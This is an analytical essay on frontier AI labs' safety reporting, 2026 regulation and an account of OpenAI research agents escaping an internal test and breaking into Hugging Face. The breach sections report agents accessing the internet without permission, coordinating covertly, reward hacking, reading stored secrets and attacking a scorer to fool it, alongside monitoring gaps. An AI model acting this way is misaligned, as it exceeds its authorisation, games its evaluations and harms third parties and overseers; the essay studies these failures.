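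These are good reasons to plan the release around the report, for instance by keeping the early trial small, but weaker reasons to give the model to everyone first. An early report informs customers such as hospitals and schools. It also lets outside experts spot missing test results, such as those for open-ended chemistry, in time for the lab to run the tests before most people have access. If a test found a serious problem after a wide release, the lab would have to withdraw a product that people already rely on.

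Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute and Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, who signed the letter, compared the release to selling a car before checking that it was safe. If Google's account is right, a closer comparison would be a carmaker that ran some crash tests but didn't publish the results.

### OpenAI and GPT-4.1

In February 2025, OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports. It published the safety report 22 days later, the same delay as for Google's first Gemini 2.5 Pro model card. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April and said it would not publish a safety report for that model at all.

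Its reason was that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", because OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat it on many benchmarks. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and GPT-4.1 did not. Scores that Google collected for its May card bear OpenAI out:

| Benchmark | GPT-4.1 | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 66.3% | 83.3% | 84.0% |
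| Difficult questions from many fields (Humanity's Last Exam) | 5.4% | 20.3% | 18.8% |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 54.6% | 69.1% | 63.8% |

The companies didn't run all these tests in the same way, so small differences mean little, but GPT-4.1 was clearly behind. The White House commitments covered only models more powerful than the industry frontier, so OpenAI could fairly argue that it owed no report for GPT-4.1. Google could hardly have argued the same for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because it had advertised the model as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins".

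OpenAI's position also makes some sense as a judgement about risk. If o3 had not reached the High threshold in the company's Preparedness Framework, a generally weaker model probably hadn't either. But a weaker model can still be better at one dangerous task, or worse at refusing harmful requests, which depends more on training than ability. A system card would normally cover both dangerous capabilities and refusals.

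Kahn and Nolan also pointed out that OpenAI promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which OpenAI's own tests had found to pose some risks, though below the level that would have stopped its release. Without a report, outsiders couldn't know how much closer GPT-4.1 was to that level. The comparison with o3 makes it unlikely that GPT-4.1 had crossed it, but anyone building a product on the model had to rely on that inference.

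OpenAI's argument would also let a lab release increasingly capable models without reports, as long as it reported on its strongest one. But the thresholds in the safety frameworks depend on what each model can do, however it compares with the lab's other models. A model that can help a novice make a biological weapon is just as dangerous if a more capable one already exists.

### Gemini 3 to Gemini 4

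Google's reporting became fuller with Gemini 3. Its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, in April 2025, hadn't mentioned the Frontier Safety Framework. Google issued the third version of the framework that September, and in November, the month it released Gemini 3 Pro, it published a separate document about severe risks, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The report covered weapons, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation (a model's ability to change people's beliefs or behaviour in damaging ways). It also took an exploratory approach to misalignment, in place of the earlier category of deceptive alignment. Google DeepMind now directs readers to such reports for its full results and to the model cards for summaries. Those summaries can leave out important information, and the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro left out the late changes to that model.

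By 2026 Google was also putting new models into many products at once. Fast Company Middle East's *Google DeepMind’s Tulsee Doshi says AI’s next phase depends on user trust* (2026) reported that much of what Google announced at its I/O developer conference, including personal agents, code generators and search tools, ran on Gemini 3.5. When a model is deployed that quickly, a safety report published three weeks late comes after most of the decisions it could have informed.

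Google was more cautious with Gemini 4 Argon. It announced the model on 30 September 2026 but withheld it from the public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). It offered Argon first to vetted cybersecurity defenders through the Fairwind Program. Zorz's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reported that these defenders and Google's own teams would get a version without the usual restrictions on hacking.

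The caution is understandable given how capable Argon appeared to be. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro had failed 8 of 12 hard hacking challenges, but Google said Argon could find serious software flaws, confirm them and repair them without human help. Argon had found a flaw that earlier frontier models had missed, which exposed sensitive personal information in software used by hospitals around the world. Giving defenders the model first would allow them some time to repair such flaws before attackers could use Argon to look for them.

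Google said that internal and external red teams had attacked its safeguards, and that it was still adjusting them in response to early testers. It was also taking part in the US government's voluntary scheme for access to models before release. It had given the British institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release.

On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced the model's general release to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Google published a post about the model's safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), two hours later, according to the time stamps. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the detailed account in more than 90 pages.

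The report has separate sections on independent outside testing for weapons, hacking and manipulation. Google also covered elicitation, how well its safeguards resisted attack, and whether the model might recognise tests or deliberately underperform in them. It concluded that Argon was automating some parts of AI research but not significantly speeding up the whole process.

The safety report for Argon came much sooner and was much more detailed than the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had taken 22 days to publish a thin card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34 days to add the detailed results. The public got Argon and a long safety report at about the same time. Google also improved the order of release by giving the model to a small group of specialists first.

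That small group still had a less restricted version of Argon for 13 days before the detailed report came out. This seems defensible for professional defenders whom Google had vetted and who needed to see what the model could do. But the old question about deployment now applies at this earlier stage. If Google had expanded the scheme to thousands of companies, the model's use could have affected many people before Google publicly documented its risks.

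Outsiders also cannot tell how much of the improvement came from Google's researchers, from the criticism in 2025 or from the model's greater danger. The law may have contributed too, since by October 2026 it required some of what Google had once done voluntarily.

### Reporting becomes a legal duty

In September 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Since 1 January 2026, developers have had to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far third-party evaluators took part. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

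SB 53 would have changed both disputes of April 2025. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, whether or not a better model exists. OpenAI could not have avoided a report on GPT-4.1 by pointing to o3 and would have needed to show that GPT-4.1's training fell below the limit.

Under the law, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Google would have had trouble persuading a court that it gave its experimental release to all free users mainly to evaluate the model, even though Doshi had said the aim was to collect feedback. The Fairwind stage of Argon's release is a closer case, because the defenders gave Google feedback but also used the model to find flaws in real software. Even if that stage counted as deployment, a short model card could have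 met the requirement, so the 13-day wait for the long report isn't in itself a sign of a breach.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks serious enough to affect society as a whole. Under the code of practice that Google and OpenAI signed, a developer sends a detailed report to the EU's AI Office, normally before it puts the model on the market. It has to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so the AI Office may know much more than the public does. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models that were on the market before August 2025, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, developers have until August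 2027 to comply.

Google published its Gemini 3 Pro report before SB 53 took effect and before the Commission could fine anyone, so enforcement can't explain the whole improvement. But the company knew that both were coming.

SB 53 sets when a lab must report but leaves it largely free to decide what to test. Developers summarise the assessments they made under safety frameworks they wrote themselves. If Google did release Gemini 2.5 Pro based on its tests of Gemini 2.0, a short, accurate statement saying so on 25 March 2025 might have satisfied the law, had it been in force.

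## May to August 2026: warnings missed before OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face

The Californian and European reporting rules mostly concern models that a company puts on the market. In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble since May.

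The best evidence of what they saw and decided is a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, along with a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Both are OpenAI's own accounts, reliable about the mistakes the company admits, but OpenAI chose what to leave out.

### Four warnings in eight weeks

In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models to work as agents, which carry out long tasks using software tools. For many of these tasks, it gave the agents no internet access and no way to communicate with each other. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and found that agents had been on the internet without permission. OpenAI did not name the team or say whom the team had told.

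The second warning came on 27 June, when a security monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to a run of ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. They found that the agents were using a message board and moving through the network, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI gave no reason for this in its report. Investigators later found that agents had taken administrator control of a shared internal service the day before the alert.

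Late on 4 July, that service crashed because the agents were using it so heavily. The next day, six days before the break-in began, responders opened a security incident and found that someone or something had gained administrator access. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service and reported the flaw to the software's maker. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

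The leaders of this response did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication, although the responders of 27 June had identified the board eight days earlier and another team had seen an agent using one in May. The leaders therefore treated the incident as a software flaw that their staff could repair, and did not realise that the models habitually looked for such flaws. By 8 July agents were on the internet again, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

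Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) reports that OpenAI noticed its agent's part in the attack only after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had been told.

The fourth warning, on 19 July, led to the discovery. OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the company's own systems, which responders did not yet connect with Hugging Face. They began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. On 20 July OpenAI compared its evidence with Hugging Face's and found that the two matched. It announced its involvement the next day.

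OpenAI's two documents differ slightly on how far the company was at fault. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the post, published the same day, it wrote that they "should have", and that weaknesses in how staff escalated the warnings contributed to the incident. Security analysts at IANS took a similar view in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026).

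There may have been other warnings. In a letter to OpenAI, 15 state attorneys general quoted Reuters' reports that an agent had left notes on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints, and that earlier tests had found disconnected monitoring systems (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Four people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company ran so many tests at once that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. These accounts are anonymous, but they fit OpenAI's own description of warnings that reached one group and not another.

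### The conditions behind the models' behaviour

OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for the kind of behaviour that later caused the breach. This is known as reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. For example, OpenAI told one agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent got hold of the original, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI's investigators also found that agents in one training run increasingly probed parts of their surroundings that they were supposed to leave alone.

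OpenAI had also tested the models with fewer safeguards than its customers' versions have. It had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking, to measure the models' full ability, and had left out the standing instructions that tell its commercial agents to stay within bounds. After the breach, OpenAI found that its usual ChatGPT set-up and instructions could make the models more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the test.

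Switching off the filters is a normal part of elicitation, but it is less clear why OpenAI also had to remove the instructions. The instructions might make a model slightly more cautious and lower its score, but OpenAI could have measured that effect. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected to descriptions of an AI system acting on its own. "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards," he told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

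A third condition was the test itself, because no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. The test's creators had suspected that some might be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also let some agents work on their tasks far longer than its products allow, and the agents rarely gave up.

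OpenAI already had results showing which tasks its models had never solved. It could have removed those tasks, or told the agents they could stop and report a task as impossible. But it would have had some reason to keep the unsolved tasks, because a task that no current model can solve can show when a later model is more capable.

The most revealing condition was a gap in monitoring, because OpenAI's researchers had spent years developing systems that read a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI ran these monitors on many of its most advanced training runs and on most internal use of its coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the breach. According to the company, the system it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

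That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the system using what it learned from this incident. Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy also doubts that such monitoring works well in practice. He argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that spotting bad behaviour in one transcript is much easier than raising a useful alarm across millions, most of which are harmless.

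His objection applies better to May than to July. The early misbehaviour was rare, and staff would have had to find it among a huge number of training transcripts. In July, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched took part in the message board. If OpenAI launched 50,000 agents and a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of those that didn't take part, it would produce about 490 false alarms. If it caught even half of the 1,200, most of its alarms would be correct, and responders would have needed to confirm only one case to stop the test.

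### What METR and Redwood Research concluded

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the models' behaviour independently. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and studied about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack, many of them aware that it went beyond their assigned task.

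Wijk and colleagues traced the attack mainly to impossible tasks and to agents' efforts to get a passing score anyway. In their account, the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but thought an automated scorer would check how they had done so. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's first announcement had given the impression that they broke in to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the agents produced their answers, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

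A scorer that rewarded agents for reporting a broken task might have removed their motive to look for the answers, whereas hiding the answers better would not have. OpenAI now says it is training its models with such scorers.

But the investigation adds very little to what outsiders know about the missed warnings. OpenAI set its scope, which excluded the training incidents of May and June, the company's own investigation and its planned remedies. Wijk and colleagues mostly examined the week from 7 to 13 July, so they could explain what the agents did but not why staff let the tests continue. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their report, although they wrote that they had disclosed any removal important to their conclusions.

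METR has since asked for more thorough investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It wants outside researchers to lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data. Küsters makes a similar proposal, based on aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. At OpenAI, such investigators would need to interview the on-call staff and read both their messages and the models' transcripts.

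### Remedies and paused work

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with the research model and its close relatives, but it found another version still in use on 29 July. It also paused reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage of training, for its newest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the end of August.

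The breach also contributed to Astra's delay, as did that model's own hacking ability. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), these two factors together led OpenAI to change several safety practices and start rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

In its August documents, OpenAI announced better isolation for its tests, more training against reward hacking and wider monitoring of chains of thought. It now requires such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the breach, undergoes reinforcement learning or evaluation with tools. It also promised clearer rules about who must hear of a warning, who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it.

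Under the most useful new rule, OpenAI expects responders to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. Staff now need a good reason to continue a test, whereas before the breach they apparently needed one to stop it. On 27 June responders had confirmed that the suspicious activity was real, so the rule would have required them to pause the test if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe enough. The rule still depends on having specialists available to judge the alerts, and OpenAI introduced it while the status of its Preparedness team was in dispute.

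By December there was some evidence that OpenAI had followed through. In October METR reported a three-week attack on OpenAI's agent monitoring, which shows that outsiders could test at least one of the remedies and that it still had weaknesses three months after the breach. The new rules on internal deployment and the embedded outside assessments followed in November. The delay to Astra also ended, and in mid-November OpenAI released a further version, GPT-6.2 Astra, which the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked second among all models.

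It is much harder to tell whether warnings now reach the right people. In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had also attacked a German wiki. According to Fortune (2026), unnamed employees said they had known about the attack for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the report. It denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, but in Fortune's account the employees had complained about executives. If they were right, OpenAI was withholding news of the attack while publicly promising to learn from another incident.

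### Investigations in the United States and Europe

The 15 attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman on 3 August. They told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop testing its models on advanced hacking until it could show that it could do so safely. But if OpenAI stopped these tests altogether, it might release a dangerous model without knowing what the model could do.

On 24 August Alabama went further and issued a subpoena, a legal demand for documents, under its consumer-protection law (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was carrying out a thorough review with outside advisers and would share its findings with the authorities (KQ2, 2026). Consumer law is an awkward fit because nobody had bought the research model that did most of the damage, so Alabama would probably have to argue that OpenAI misled people about how safely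 it develops its products in general.

Alabama's subpoena could still answer questions that OpenAI's report leaves open. The state wants to know who at the company raised safety concerns, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*, and those names could lead investigators to the team that saw the first signs in May. But some employees may be less willing to put a concern in writing if they expect a state official to read their name, which makes protecting whistleblowers more important.

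The European Commission's AI Office formally requested information from OpenAI and from Anthropic, whose model had broken into three organisations during tests. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the office considered them insufficient, *'AI must remain under human direction'* reports (Constantin, 2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of both companies could open that month. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* adds that the decision could slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

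The main legal difficulty is that the AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development of models before they go on the market. Küsters thinks this exemption probably covers the breach, because it happened in an internal test and mostly involved an unreleased model. The duty to report serious incidents also applies only to developers of models on the market. If he is right, OpenAI may not have had to tell the AI Office anything about the unreleased model.

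The exemption may not apply, because it does not cover testing in real-world conditions and the agents affected real systems. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex (2026) that the law cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent escapes into the real world. However, lawmakers may have had planned trials in mind when they excluded such testing, and OpenAI had planned a closed test.

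The Commission has also suggested that using a model inside a company might count as placing it on the market. Apollo Research has similarly argued that the Act can apply once a developer deploys a system internally. This would bring many more models under the law, including some that a company uses only to help its own engineers. But a short test would be a weaker example of internal deployment than regular use by staff.

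The Commission might also be able to act over GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the breach but was on public release by late August. OpenAI therefore has duties to the EU for that model, including assessing its risks. How far those duties applied to a test in July may depend on when the model went on the market and how closely the test related to that release.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that the Commission's plan to decide each incident separately would not give companies enough legal certainty. He said lawmakers would need to update the Act if it did not cover models that escape from tests. Updating the Act seems the better long-term solution. A court might accept a broad reading of the present law, but developers and regulators need to know before the next incident whether the law requires a report.

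### A new kind of event, or a failure to pass on what staff saw

Arguably, even an excellent safety team could not have predicted the breach. OpenAI described it as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking other systems without authorisation. The company had tested the isolated environment, but the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. Hundreds of agents also cooperated in ways that no test of a single agent would have revealed. OpenAI admitted underestimating its models' real-world hacking ability, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Alabama subpoenas OpenAI over alleged data breach* (2026).

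The breach was only partly new. An expert interviewed by Scientific American thought the agents stood out for how they combined several flaws and kept going, but had not invented a wholly new way of hacking. Researchers had known about reward hacking for a decade. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that summer that their models had hacked real systems during tests. On 20 July, the day before it announced its part in the breach, OpenAI described pausing another unreleased model that had escaped its test environment, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's staff could evidently recognise such behaviour and stop it.

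More importantly, by 5 July OpenAI had direct evidence of the danger and didn't need to predict it. Different groups of staff had already seen agents communicate without permission, reach the internet and move through the company's network, and responders had just found that someone else controlled an important service. Staff would have understood the danger much better if one person had known all of this. The second reading is therefore a more convincing explanation of why OpenAI didn't prevent the breach, although the first helps to explain why it became so serious.

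Stopping the test on 27 June might not have been enough, because another test could have led to the same result a few weeks later. The research model had picked up its habits during training, and after the July rebuild its agents set up another message board in about two days. But a pause would have given alignment researchers, who study this sort of behaviour, time to read the transcripts and explain to the security team that the problem was more than a faulty service.

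Putting most of the blame on the on-call staff would be unfair. Security teams receive many alerts, and outsiders cannot tell how unusual this one looked without knowing how many similar ones had proved harmless that spring. That excuse is much weaker for the decision to resume testing on 7 July, two days after OpenAI had confirmed a serious compromise of its own systems. When the tests restarted, its response leaders did not know what colleagues had seen in May and June.

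## February to October 2026: OpenAI's safety staff reorganised and dismissed

In July 2026, the same week OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests, news came out that it was changing who ran its safety work. Between February and October, the company disbanded one team, put its safety staff under its research leadership, lost its head of safety and dismissed three researchers, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach.

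### A closure and a merger

OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February. That team had taken on some of the AGI Readiness team's projects in 2024, so any of those projects still running had lost its team twice in about 16 months. The closure probably made little difference to how OpenAI tested any particular model, because AGI Readiness had worked on much broader questions.

Also in February, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a top safety executive after she opposed its plan to allow AI erotica on ChatGPT. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that OpenAI said it had fired her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false". The timing doesn't establish who is right. A researcher resigned the same week because she thought ChatGPT's new advertising could be used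 to manipulate people.

The larger change came in July. Wired reported on the 10th that Johannes Heidecke, who had run OpenAI's safety systems since 2024, was leaving. His work included the tests for dangerous capabilities. According to Stan, chief research officer Mark Chen told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who received the new title of VP of Research and Safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems while the company looked for a permanent head. Stan noted that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

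OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face the next day. The company didn't learn of the breach for another ten days, so it can't have been the reason for the merger. No public evidence shows that the merger made the missed warnings more likely, though it conceivably could have, since people often stop passing things on when they are unsure who their manager is. Staff had already failed to pass on the first warning in May.

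### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the breach. According to Constantin's summary of the report, senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological risk and for cybersecurity. Nobody appeared to have lost a job. The company reportedly described the change as streamlining ahead of a public share sale.

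OpenAI disputed this the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, adding that the company's research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. The Next Web, which had repeated it, admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment first.

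In both accounts, OpenAI has divided the work by subject and made a senior person responsible for each part. The accounts differ on whether these people and their staff still make up a team. OpenAI's answer shows that the subject leaders have the same boss, whom the company had not previously named as the person in charge of this work. But people can share a boss without working together, or work together closely from different departments.

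Part of the dispute may therefore be about wording. It would help to know whether the specialists still plan their tests together and who writes the Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's description is more accurate if one group still does this work for all three subjects. If each department submits its own part, the Financial Times was right about what matters, even if OpenAI has kept the name.

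Constantin mainly objected that no single team now had the whole picture. OpenAI could fairly reply that Jain does, and that the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on every subject. The three subjects also match the categories OpenAI tracks under its Preparedness Framework, so none of them lacks a leader. A problem that doesn't fit the categories is harder to assign. The Hugging Face breach involved hacking, but it also involved agents cooperating without permission and training that had rewarded them for cheating. A cybersecurity specialist might reasonably have thought the last two were somebody else's job.

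### Independent assessors and embedded ones

The argument about Preparedness is partly about where in a company safety testers should work. The company can put them in a separate group that doesn't answer to the people building the model, or embed them in the teams that build it. Independence matters more for Preparedness than it did for the Superalignment team, because safety testers judge their colleagues' work.

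Embedded assessors usually have better access, since they can see problems while a model is still in training. An independent assessor may first see the model when it is nearly finished, and then has to work out from its behaviour what went wrong in training. Embedding is also quicker, which matters when testers have only a week or two. An embedded specialist can ask for a change the same afternoon, whereas an outside group has to request the model, set up tests and write a report that persuades someone else to act.

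The drawback is a conflict of interest, because an embedded assessor may depend for promotion on a manager who wants to release the model on time. Even an honest assessor can come to share the team's view of which risks are worth a delay. Since OpenAI's merger, Glaese has faced this conflict at a more senior level, because she is responsible for both research and safety. She can quickly settle disagreements between the two, and move people or computing power to a safety problem without negotiating with another department. But she also has to weigh a delay to her own research programme against a risk that may never happen.

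Some evidence suggests that such pressure mattered before the breach. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter to Sam Altman from 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas. Citing the New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing needed to go quickly to keep the release dates. OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August.

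If this is accurate, it is worse than the failures OpenAI has admitted. OpenAI says that in those cases staff noticed signs of trouble but the right people did not hear about them. In this case, employees reportedly told people who had the power to act, and those people put the schedule first. But this report comes from a newspaper by way of a political letter, and the executives may have had a fuller answer than the one the lawmakers quoted.

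An independent group would not necessarily have done better. OpenAI's Preparedness team was separate in 2024 but had only a week to test GPT-4o, because the company's leaders had fixed the launch date. Independence protects an assessor's judgement, but a company can ignore it unless the assessor can also stop a release.

Dividing the work by subject creates a further problem, because risks can combine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker needs to grow a dangerous pathogen and also to get past a DNA supplier's computerised checks. Without AI, the attacker has a 10% chance of managing each step. If the two steps are independent, the chance of managing both is

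0.10 × 0.10 = 1%

Now suppose that a new model doubles the chance of success at each step, to 20%. The biology specialist reports that the model doubles the risk in biology, and the hacking specialist reports the same for hacking. Each may find that tolerable. But the chance of managing both steps is now

0.20 × 0.20 = 4%

The attack has become four times as likely, but neither specialist's report contains that figure. A single team would be more likely to work it out. Three specialists who report to the same head could also work it out, if she asks them for a joint estimate and they have time to make one.

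A lab could combine the two arrangements by embedding most of its specialists, to give them access, and keeping a small separate group that reads all their results and can hold up a release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group resembles such a group, but the company's leaders can override it.

### The October dismissals

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said at the time that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR's part in it. He had also co-written the 2023 study that warned about sycophancy in AI assistants.

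On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied acting outside their job mandates. Each also posted an explanation on X. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported what Korbak and Wang said the company had told them.

| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason for the dismissal, according to the researcher | Defence in the letter |
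|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | monitoring models' chains of thought; contact with METR | OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it was the way he communicated with METR | he tried to follow the rules as they stood, while OpenAI was still writing new ones |
| Wang | safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough | OpenAI told her it was because she had accessed an executive's email | she had access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it; she opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |
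| Balesni | tests for misalignment; an effort by several companies to keep models monitorable | he believes it was for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation" | he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents |

OpenAI responded on 9 October. CBS News quotes its statement that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. It did not connect the dismissals with METR or the breach. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and gave no further details.

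According to a more specific account later in the month, OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt on the encrypted messaging app Signal. Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, was one of the three outsiders who had investigated the agents' behaviour. Constantin reported that the researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company.

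Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak, because many people use the setting for ordinary privacy. An employer can still reasonably worry about them, because once the messages are gone, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can show whether the researchers sent anything confidential. A company that gives outsiders unusual access to an unreleased model has good reason to want a record of what its staff tell them.

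The researchers wrote that the investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time". Someone can easily break a rule in good faith under those conditions. That makes a breach of some rule quite plausible, but it would also be a reason to give a warning before a dismissal. OpenAI called the policies "clear", and it could support that by publishing the ones that applied in August, without saying anything about the three people.

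It seems unlikely that OpenAI dismissed the researchers just for their views on monitoring. The letter quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as calling the ability to monitor chains of thought "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction", which is close to what they had argued. According to the letter, board members and senior executives knew that Balesni was working on the subject. OpenAI may still have objected to how much the researchers discussed it with outsiders. On 1 September The Information had published an article about a technique in the Astra model that could make such monitoring harder. The researchers deny being its source and say the article damaged their work.

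Critics called the researchers whistleblowers from the first day. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) quotes a campaigner as saying Altman was "allegedly firing the very people hired to keep us safe", and the House Democrats wrote of "apparent whistleblowers". Korbak and colleagues defend themselves somewhat differently. They say they revealed nothing confidential and were doing the jobs OpenAI had given them, whereas a whistleblower usually reveals something the employer wants to hide and argues that the public needed to know. If they are right, the case is about ordinary safety work with outsiders, which many more employees do than whistleblowing.

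### Will others keep quiet?

Korbak and colleagues wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". Wang argued on X that the message to OpenAI's staff was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next, "without being told why". OpenAI replied that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust".

OpenAI may have had a sound reason for the dismissals that had nothing to do with safety concerns, but its staff may still be afraid, because their fear depends on what they believe the reason was. An employee who doesn't know which conversation with METR led to Korbak's dismissal can protect their own job only by talking to METR less. The company probably can't publish a full account of the three people's conduct, for legal reasons and out of fairness to them. But it could do what the letter asks and set out how staff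 may work with outside safety organisations.

Even a moderate drop in people's willingness to report a problem can make it much more likely that nobody does. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five employees notice a problem and each independently has a 50% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.5^5, or about 3%. If each employee's chance of reporting it falls to 20%, the chance that nobody does rises to 0.8^5, or about 33%. In practice the rise could be larger, since people who are afraid for the same reason tend to keep quiet together.

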